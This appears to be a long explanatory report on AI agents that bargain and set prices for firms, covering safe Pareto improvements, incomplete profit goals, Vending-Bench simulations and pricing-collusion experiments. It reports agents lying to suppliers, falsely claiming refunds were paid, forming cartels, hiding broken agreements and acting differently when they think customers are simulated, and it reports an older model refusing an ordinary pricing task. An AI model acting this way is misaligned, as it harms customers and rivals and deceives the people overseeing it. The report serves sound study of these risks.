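The buyer and seller who talked their agents out of a $20 deal would both have gained from jointly changing their instructions. But to agree on a price in advance, they would have to agree on what their agents would otherwise have done, and each may expect its own agent to win. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that avoid this disagreement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. New instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to do at least as well under them as under the default instruction to play the game as well as possible. Principals often delegate a negotiation because they can't work out the best play themselves, so it helps that they don't need to forecast what their agents would do.

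Their main example, the Demand Game, concerns two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament sends a commission, which decides whether to bring an army and whether to demand the desert. Bringing an army is better for a country whatever the other one does. If only one country is armed, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Under the default instructions, both commissions therefore bring armies, and if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

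| | Value to each country, both armed | Value to each country, both unarmed | Value the commissions must use when unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 | −3 and −3 |
| **One demands** | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| **Neither demands** | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The safe improvement is for both parliaments to forbid armies and tell their commissions to treat two unarmed demands as a war. The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have fought, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and all other results are unchanged.

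The false valuation in the last column is essential. If the commissions used the true values, an unarmed country would always do better by demanding than by holding back, so both would demand and each would get 1. A country that had expected to get the desert, worth 2 to it, would then reject the plan.

The gain does not depend on how often the commissions would have fought, but one case illustrates its size. In the only symmetric equilibrium of the armed game, each commission demands with probability 1/4. War then breaks out with probability 1/16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions, the same choices give each country an expected payoff of 1.

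Neither country can safely disarm alone, so each country's instruction must apply only if the other has given an analogous one, and the fallback must be an armed demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that the instructions are public and binding. They show that conditional instructions can then support any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium, as long as the default gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

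Two firms in a patent dispute might use the same device. Their agents would negotiate as if a breakdown in talks led to a lawsuit, but the firms would have agreed beforehand to accept an arbitrator's estimate of the court's award instead of suing, which would save the legal costs.

Sometimes only one side needs to change its agent's goal. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots depend on a shared resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so Robot 2 guards it, which slows both robots down. Robot 1's owner forbids theft and adjusts the robot's goal so that it chooses between two projects exactly as it would have before. Robot 2 can then stop guarding. If both robots would have worked on the first project, their owners get 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4, and both owners also do better under every other combination of projects. A firm could use a change like this with a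 counterpart that reads the firm's instructions to its agent but can't make commitments of its own.

Payments between firms also make more improvements possible. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the game of Chicken. If both players dare, they get −9 each, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0, but it never chooses to because swerving is always better for it. The players first agree what each pair of tokens will trigger, and then each chooses a "dare" or "swerve" token. If Player 1 chooses "dare" and Player 2 chooses "swerve", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3. Two "dare" tokens trigger a lottery between both players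 daring and both swerving, worth −2 each on average. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players have the same reasons to choose "dare" or "swerve" as in the original game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several such schemes on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. Random payoffs are a weak guide to real negotiations, so these results are mainly evidence of how widely each method applies relative to the others.

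### Assumptions and objections

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the agents. First, the agents never choose an option if another is better whatever the opponent does, and removing such inferior options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions are reasonable for ideal players, but the second is doubtful for language models, which can act differently when a prompt is reworded. An agent might demand less if its instructions contain the word "war" than if they contain "arbitration" instead. The second assumption can also fail for people, and Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that players may coordinate on an option because its name stands out.

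"Safe" refers only to the principals. Oesterheld and Conitzer give mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a simple instance of their definition. In the example market with two output levels, this means the firms jointly instruct their agents to keep output low, which is price-fixing at the buyers' expense.

Even the principals may not want to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes several obstacles in its research agenda on the subject. One resembles the way insurance can make drivers less careful. If a breakdown leads to cheap arbitration instead of a lawsuit, a firm may tell its agent to demand more. The other firm will then join only if it is confident that joining won't lead to higher demands. This condition is hard to state precisely, because an agent might demand 60% of the gains whether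 or not its counterpart joins, yet have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse.

The firms may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which replaces the old bargaining problem with a new one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that side payments tend to make the new problem harder, because they let firms shift gains from one side to the other.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that renegotiate. Each program bargains as it would have anyway, and if the result is wasteful, the programs switch to an outcome better for both. For example, one firm's agent may insist on half of a joint saving and the other's on 80%. Both would keep those demands but go to arbitration when the demands clashed. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that under certain assumptions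 about the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to join such a scheme, and the scheme leaves neither agent worse off than if that agent had conceded everything. The scheme also requires each agent to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, which takes much more than reading one instruction.

Private instructions are thus as much of an obstacle here as they are to strategic delegation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores commitments that others can check after the event. In the Demand Game, everyone can later see whether an army arrived, but not how a commission valued an unarmed clash. Baumann raises a related difficulty in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. When an agent adopts a substitute goal to draw threats away from what its principal cares about, the threatener may not know how attractive a target the substitute is compared with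 the original.

Oesterheld himself has pointed out a gap in the justification. The proof compares the safe instructions with only one default, in which the agents play the true game as well as they can. A firm that can publicly bind its agent could instead bind it to the sales goal, or to a price it will never go below, and the proof does not establish that the safe instructions are better for the firm than those commitments. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, substitute goals also arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, so it may be too late for a firm that has already promised never to go above $48.

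## Profit goals that leave the rules unsaid

A firm that practises strategic delegation knowingly gives its agent a goal that differs from its own. More often, a firm does this without noticing. A manager writes "maximise profit" and forgets that the firm also wants its customers back next year, or assumes that the agent will obey the law.

### What an objective omits

An incomplete specification is an objective that omits things the principal cares about or the law requires. The idea comes from the economics of contracts, where a complete contingent contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) notes that attempts to write one end up complex and strange. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and may have to be. They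 compare such contracts with the rewards that developers set for AI systems, which also differ from what the designer, the user and anyone else affected by the system value. Hadfield and Koh later made the same comparison.

The agent that must buy 500 pallets at no more than $12 each might invent a rival quote to get the price down to $11. This would follow its instruction exactly and save the firm $500. If the supplier finds out and refuses to deal with the firm again, the firm may lose more than it saved. A goal that covered several years of profit would include that loss. But if the supplier never finds out, the harm won't appear in any measure of the firm's profit, because the supplier bears it.

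Omissions do more damage when the stated goal is easy to measure and what it leaves out is not. In a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. A stronger reward for the better-measured tasks leaves less effort for the rest.

Suppose a shop's agent can send 100 messages a day, some to bargain with suppliers and some to deal with complaints. Sending *x* messages to suppliers saves the firm 20√*x* dollars, and sending *y* messages about complaints is worth 20√*y* dollars because satisfied customers come back. The best division is 50 and 50, which is worth about $141 on each side, or $283 in total. If the firm scores the agent only on what it saves with suppliers, the agent sends all 100 messages to suppliers. Its score rises from 141 to 200, so a manager who looked only at the score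 would think the shop was doing better, but the total value to the firm falls from $283 to $200.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than a bonus for the only part of the job it can measure. An AI agent earns no wage, and the closest equivalent to a fixed one may be an instruction to run the shop well. This gives the agent no number to maximise but leaves more to its judgement.

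People usually fill such gaps without help. A shop assistant whose boss wants as much money as possible in the till will still refund a customer for a flat bottle of cola. She knows what customers and colleagues consider fair, and that cheating could get her fired or taken to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call for research on AI that can connect an incomplete contract to the norms and penalties outside it, as people do.

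An AI agent can learn norms through training, because its model is trained on a great deal of text about fair dealing and its developer may have rewarded it for honesty. Sanctions are less straightforward, because the agent has no job or liberty to lose. A fine can influence an agent that maximises money, but only if the agent expects to be fined.

A manager who leaves the rules out of a profit goal may have forgotten them, or may prefer not to know whether the agent breaks them. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which people cheated more when they could delegate the task to an AI system. The effect was strongest when they could give the system a high-level goal and so never had to write an explicitly dishonest instruction.

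### A simulated year with no rules

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School tested how AI agents pursue profit when their instructions neither tell them to cut legal or ethical corners nor prohibit it. They had 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and maximise its profit. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes their working paper, which they wrote with the help of Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses.

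Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and soft drinks. It had to find suppliers online, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own retail prices and handle complaints. In some runs an agent worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could e-mail each other.

Soltes and Jung found what they call a "broad pattern" of misconduct. Agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal product variation, or invented company policies to avoid processing returns. In the shared market, some agreed on prices, and three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called it a "declaration of war". Soltes says the agents engaged in the misconduct deliberately to raise profit.

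The simulation charged each agent $2 a day plus a fee for the tokens it used (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), so longer reasoning cost more. According to their reasoning logs, the agents weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review.

A rough calculation shows why. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of a similar simulation by Andon Labs, gives a charge of $100 per million output tokens. At that rate, 5,000 tokens of reasoning about a complaint cost 50 cents. Suppose a drink costs $2 and half of all complaints are justified. Examining each complaint and refunding the justified ones costs $1.50 on average, refunding everyone without checking costs $2, and ignoring everyone costs nothing. If the agent couldn't ignore complaints, it would examine them when the reasoning cost less than $1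 per complaint and refund everyone when it cost more. The fee therefore discourages reasoning, but ignoring complaints is the cheapest option because there is no rule about refunds.

This holds only if unhappy customers don't reduce the agent's profit. If each neglected complaint lost the business $3 in later sales, an agent that maximised profit would pay the justified ones without any rule. But sales lost after the simulated year ends don't count towards that profit.

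The Gazette's account gives examples of the kinds of misconduct but not rates for each model, and the paper is still under peer review. Runs without a prohibition also cannot show how much one would have helped.

### Vending-Bench and the Arena

Andon Labs's own tests record individual models in more detail. In Vending-Bench 2, a single agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The simulation includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

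Unlike Harvard's instruction, the one in Vending-Bench tells the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. An agent could reasonably read this as permission to break rules, so misconduct in Vending-Bench is weaker evidence of how agents behave when a goal merely leaves the rules out.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay each other. Andon Labs reports their balances, but their rank matters too. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's tests for Anthropic, quotes an Arena instruction that "only the most profitable agents" may continue after a year and that the others face shutdown. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the mission in the July 2026 round as making more money than the other models. The Arena therefore gives each agent a goal of making a profit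 and a goal of making more than its rivals, and the second goal can reward the spiteful behaviour that Schaffer described.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged a record $8,017.59 in the solo test, beating the previous best of $5,478.16 by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it did so partly by deceiving suppliers and by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that the agent won a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had also ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. Its review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it recruited all three rivals into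 a price-fixing cartel.

An early version of Anthropic's next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, was even more aggressive. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed.

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports no deception or attempts to gain power over rivals. The model still fixed prices and divided up markets, but less often than its predecessors. In one run, it considered whether rivals might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation's rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It earned much less than earlier Opus models in the solo test and lost to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

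Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reversed part of this improvement two weeks later. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", yet later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". It finished behind both opponents.

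Because five runs are few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But even after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of e-mails, Fable 5 sent e-mails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

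The press most often misreports the latest round, held in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 set a solo record, averaging $11,181.87 over five runs, but came second in the Arena. The Japanese site TechFeed reports the two results separately, but TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) present the solo figure as the outcome of the competition. The table gives each model's approximate final balance in the Arena and the number of truces it broke across all runs.

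| | Final balance | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI)** | $7,400 | 2 |
| **Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic)** | $7,000 | 11 |
| **Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI)** | $3,200 | 1 |

The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models. All three were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the incentive to undercut was strong. If three sellers split 300 customers evenly at $2.15, each earns $65, while a seller that takes nearly all of them at $2.14 earns about $192.

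Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then cut its own prices too, and Sol asked the simulation's management to punish it. Opus 5 later rejected a proposed price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it also proposed that each agent sell different products, which can break the same law. When it offered to end the price war, it planned in its private reasoning to keep undercutting on the products with the highest margins. It also broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week. Agents could report one another to the management, but every report received the same automatic reply, and nobody intervened.

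TechRepublic also reports the refunds. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54, while Sol paid $655 and still won.

### Whether the goal is to blame

Many commentators conclude from these results that a bare profit goal leads agents to misbehave. The argument needs four premises:

1. The instruction asks for profit and sets no limits on how to get it.
2. Some conduct that customers, suppliers or the law would object to raises profit.
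3. The agent is capable of finding such conduct.
4. Neither the agent's training nor any penalty it expects holds it back.

If all four premises are true, an agent that pursues its stated goal will misbehave. The premise about missing limits holds for the Harvard study, and judging by the logs, current models can almost certainly find ways to cheat. The disagreement is about whether cheating is profitable and what might restrain an agent.

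Some of this behavior clearly pays. A 40% discount on supplies is valuable to a small shop, however the agent obtained it. The benefit of withholding refunds is less clear. If Sol's $655 in refunds covers the same six runs as Opus 5's $8.54, Sol paid about $109 per run, or 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 5 saved roughly that much by ignoring its customers and still finished about $400 behind Sol. In an earlier Arena test, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and earned more than Opus 4.7, which refunded none.

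These results show that an agent can win without cheating its customers. They don't show that refunds help, because the models compared also buy, stock and price differently. Measuring what refunds cost would require running the same model with and without a rule that it must pay them. Sol's own conduct was also flawed, since it started the price agreement and was the first to break it.

Better buying and pricing were also probably worth far more than anything an agent could save on refunds. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the solo test, more than five times Opus 5's record.

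Andon Labs traced Opus 4.8's losses mostly to plain mistakes, not to its better behavior, though it behaved better and earned less. It left its machine nearly empty, charged far more for cola than its rivals and kept the price up after sales stopped, and in one run sent over $9,000 to a supplier selling a worthless "membership". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did much better at a lower reasoning setting, perhaps because it filled its memory less often. Only its weaker bargaining might have come from its honesty. Opus 4.7, which invented rival quotes, got suppliers down to about half of what Opus 4.8 paid. Worse behavior didn't guarantee better results, however, since Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and lost to it in the Arena.

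Training better explains the change in conduct. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. The company found that this training contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. A social-media post that Backlist reproduces also cites the model's published documentation to explain its weaker score. Removing the training may therefore have led to both better behaviour and lower earnings, without either causing the other.

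The models also differed in why they held back, when they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, declined to collude and wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 declined, its reasoning was usually about the risk of punishment. Human employees are similarly restrained by norms and fear of punishment. An agent restrained only by fear of punishment is likely to behave worse once it works out that nobody acts on reports. In one July run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund e-mails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

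When it released Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That finding is compatible with the Arena results because Anthropic measured deception in standard audits, while the Arena combines a profit goal with rivals and a management that never acts. A firm choosing an agent for price negotiations would learn more from a test under conditions like its own.

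A bare profit goal contributes to misconduct but doesn't determine it, since models whose instructions left out the same rules behaved very differently. Measuring how much the wording changes a single model's conduct would require experiments that vary the instruction and keep everything else fixed.

### What simulated customers can show

Critics of these tests object that the agents may know the customers aren't real. Many people who would never cheat a shopkeeper happily lie in a board game. The logs give this objection some support. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 speculated about what punishments the simulation might contain. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, acknowledges the problem in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) published. He says an evaluator can't tell whether such a test shows how an agent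 would treat a real customer or how it acts when it believes nobody can suffer.

Even if the objection is right, it is only reassuring if agents can reliably recognise real customers, and Petersson argues that nobody has shown they can. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic recreations of the same tasks 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that was honest only with customers it believed to be real would presumably mistake some real customers for simulated ones and cheat them.

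Fable 5 lied and colluded, but would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. This also fits poorly with the objection that the model simply concluded nothing in a simulation matters, since it should then have been willing to commit fraud too. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easy to detect, regardless of how harmful it is. Developers may also have trained the model more heavily against obvious fraud than against soft deception in bargaining.

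The simulations are thus reasonably good evidence that current models will cheat under a profit goal when they expect no consequences, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent would cheat a real firm's customers.

### The agent that gave money away

Agents in real shops have tended to fail in the other direction. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop in San Francisco for about a month. They told it to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. Futurism recounts that a similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* did worse and was ruined by giveaways and odd purchases.

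The profit goal in the office shop was also incomplete. It left out that a customer's request for a discount is no reason to grant one, and that the agent should check its costs before agreeing to a price. A human shopkeeper would hardly need to be told either. Unlike Opus 5, which kept its customers' money, this agent gave its principal's money to customers, as one might expect from a model that its developer had trained to be helpful to whoever is writing to it.

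The two cases differ in too many ways to explain their different outcomes. Sonnet 3.7 was an older and weaker model, its customers were real colleagues who enjoyed testing it, and they could keep arguing until it gave in. Anthropic attributes part of the failure to poor tools, and for the second phase it added a customer database, better inventory management and a second agent to act as chief executive. Andon Labs has since collected more cases from physical machines. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with agents making all the business decisions.

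Making an agent more honest can also make it easier to exploit again. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 business training that covered much of what the office shopkeeper lacked, including resistance to people who try to exploit an agent, but the training also made the model less honest. Opus 4.8, which did not get that training, did not lie to its suppliers, but it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had.

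## Instructions, framing and the model's own dispositions

The vending-machine tests gave different models much the same profit goal, and the models behaved differently. Other experiments kept the same model and changed the wording of its instructions, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one simulated market, a few harmless-looking phrases changed prices substantially, while in a market for real goods, instructions to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

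A disposition is a tendency that a model has from training, regardless of its instructions. It is easy to confuse with ability. Two agents may both charge too little, one because it can't work out a better price and the other because it habitually undercuts. A more capable model would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found an unusually clear example of a model's own disposition while choosing a model for the experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They asked several models to set prices for a seller with no competitors. In two of its three runs, Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, refused the task ten times in a row, which ended each run within six periods. In one refusal it wrote that detailed pricing advice could "take advantage of consumers", a concern its instruction had not mentioned.

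### Two wordings of one profit goal

In the main experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and an agent sets each firm's price. Each customer buys from A, buys from B or buys nothing. If A charges *p* and B charges *s*, A sells

100 × e^(4(2 − *p*)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*)) + e^(4(2 − *s*)) + 1)

units, where the 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both firms charge 1.47, sell about 47 units and earn 22.29. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92, sell about 37 units of each product and earn 33.75 on each. At that price either firm is tempted to undercut. If A drops to 1.70 while B stays at 1.92, A earns about 41 and B about 22.

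Both agents ran on GPT-4, and each run lasted 300 periods. Before setting a price, an agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, its own notes from the previous period, and a record of its sales, its profits and both firms' prices over the last 100 periods. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was an AI system, and the agents could not exchange messages.

Fish and colleagues wrote two instructions that made long-run profit the agent's top priority and told it to explore many pricing strategies. The cautious instruction added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The exploratory instruction suggested "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and noted that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. It also told the agent to settle on a strategy only when confident that no other would earn more.

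Both agents received the same instruction in each run, with 21 runs per instruction, and the comparison covers the last 50 periods. Under the exploratory instruction, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the Nash price and the joint monopoly price. Under the cautious instruction, prices were substantially higher and in some runs exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to the maximum. Neither instruction mentioned the rival's profit or hinted at cooperation.

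When the researchers asked new agents whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more, agents with either instruction answered yes 20 times out of 20. The reminder therefore seems to have worked by drawing attention to information the model already had. The agents' notes fit this explanation, since exploratory agents wrote more about undercutting and experimenting, while cautious agents wrote more about holding prices steady and reacting to the competitor.

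But the two texts differ in several phrases, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Some of the lower prices may also come from agents simply following instructions, because an agent told not to settle until it is confident may still be trying low prices in period 250.

The cautious instruction produced near-monopoly profits only when both firms used it. When one agent had the cautious instruction and the other the exploratory one, the cautious agent charged more and earned less than its rival. A firm that chose the cautious instruction for its higher profits might therefore not get them.

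Wording had an even larger effect in an auction. Two bidders valued an item equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. In equilibrium both bid the full value and gain nothing. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often made 0.6%. Both statements are true, and any bidder would already know them. The higher profits under the first wording came at the seller's expense.

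### The fear of a price war

Neither instruction mentioned price wars, so Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for the phrase. It appeared in only 239 of 88,419 sentences. Nearly all of these were about avoiding a price war, and about 60% of those came from agents with the cautious instruction.

That is only a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not drive its choices. The researchers therefore rewound the runs to early periods, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers deleted the notes in both tests, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

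The sentence about price wars raised prices by 0.058 under the exploratory instruction but only 0.020 under the cautious one. The researchers conclude that the cautious instruction already inclines an agent to avoid price wars, even when its notes don't mention them. If so, the effects of the instruction and the model's disposition aren't simply additive. Training gave GPT-4 a tendency to avoid price wars, and the wording strengthened or weakened it. Nobody has traced which part of the training produced this tendency.

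The implanted sentences show that this fear contributes to high prices, but not how large its contribution is. Their effect is small compared with the gap of 0.22 between the exploratory agents' average price and the Nash price. But this is the effect of one sentence on one price, and the rival's reaction could magnify it over hundreds of periods.

Another test shows that an instruction's effect is hard to predict from its wording. In theory, impatient sellers find high prices harder to sustain because they care less about later punishment. The researchers rewrote the exploratory instruction to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model think about it more. A simpler explanation is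 that the instruction didn't specify how strongly to prefer early profit, and an agent with only a slight preference still has good reason to avoid a price war.

### Later models

In February 2026, two years after the original runs, Fish and colleagues gave the cautious instruction to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and again found prices well above the Nash level.

| | Average price | Average profit of each firm |
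|---|---|---|
| **One-shot Nash equilibrium** | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| **GPT-4, exploratory instruction** | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| **GPT-4, exploratory instruction preferring early profit** | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| **GPT-4, cautious instruction** | substantially above 1.69 | close to 33.75 |
| **GPT-5.2, cautious instruction** | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| **Joint monopoly** | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The cautious instruction therefore had less effect on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-4. The tendency towards high prices has survived the change of model, but the researchers did not give GPT-5.2 the exploratory instruction, so this work does not show whether the wording still matters as much. In a follow-up, the same group found the tendency to varying degrees in other models, including some from the Claude and Gemini families.

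Asking the model how it would behave cannot replace such tests. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion. It said it would not and that collusion is illegal and unethical.

### Haggling over other people's belongings

Project Deal, Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings, varied the model as well as the instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same 69 people, goods and instructions. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of having an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead. The four markets produced 782 deals, of which people carried out 186, all from one of the all-Opus markets.

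The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, a broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

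Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with, so part of the price difference may come from finding keener buyers or cheaper sellers rather than from tougher haggling.

The people with the weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A firm that judges its negotiating agent by whether the deals look reasonable may miss that it is paying too much.

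Some participants had asked for a friendly agent and others for an aggressive one. One wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from sellers who asked for aggressive agents sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the remaining difference was around $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive agents paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, which was not significant either.

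The agents followed instructions about their manner well enough. When one employee asked for the style of an "exasperated cowboy down on his luck", his agent tipped its hat and sighed about dusty trails throughout every negotiation. But a tougher manner did not reliably produce a better price.

This null result is weaker than the result about models. People chose their own bargaining style, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways, such as owning better goods. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported p-value for aggressive buyers, 0.778, implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction. The data therefore can't rule out that aggressive instructions saved buyers as much as the stronger model did. Project Swap gives the null result some support, because Anthropic assigned the instructions and ruthlessness again mattered much less than the choice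 of model.

### Why wording mattered in one market and not the other

The pricing agents interacted 300 times, and each price was partly a response to earlier ones. If a phrase makes one agent a little less willing to undercut, its rival faces fewer price cuts and has less reason to make its own, which gives the first agent even less reason to cut. The effect of a small difference in wording can grow this way. Negotiations over a bicycle end after a few messages, so there is less opportunity for the effect to build.

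The two markets also differ in who resists higher prices. Two sellers can both gain by charging more, which harms only customers, and the simulation models customers with a formula, so they can't negotiate. When two agents haggle, every dollar one gains comes from the other. A buyer's agent with a limit of $15 won't pay $20 however fierce the seller's agent sounds, and it may find another seller. The numbers in an instruction can matter more than its tone because they set the range within which the agents bargain.

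Fish and colleagues usually gave both agents the same instruction, but in Project Deal an aggressive agent met counterparts with every kind of instruction. Project Deal therefore could not show what happens when a whole market adopts one style.

Finally, neither study could compare the effect of wording with that of model ability. The pricing experiment gave both instructions to the same model. Ability did matter in its earlier test without competitors, where GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs and none of the other four models found it once. Project Deal compared a weak model with a strong one but never asked participants to state the same goal in two ways. A firm buying a used van could reasonably focus on choosing a good model and setting sensible limits. A firm whose agent will reprice the same product every day should also test several wordings, ideally against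 different rivals.

### Prompts that contain the strategy

An experimenter who means to change only the framing of a goal can easily change the goal itself. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes an experiment in which two Gemini agents chose how much of two products to make. With a prompt about efficient production, each agent specialised in one product within two rounds, which divided the market between them. With a prompt about aggressive tactics, they had only partly specialised after five rounds. Jain and Kiran attribute the difference to language, but the aggressive prompt also told each agent to outperform its competitor and capture market share. Those objectives differ from profit and leave less room for sharing a market. The difference could also be due to chance, because the paper describes only one run of ten rounds with each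 prompt.

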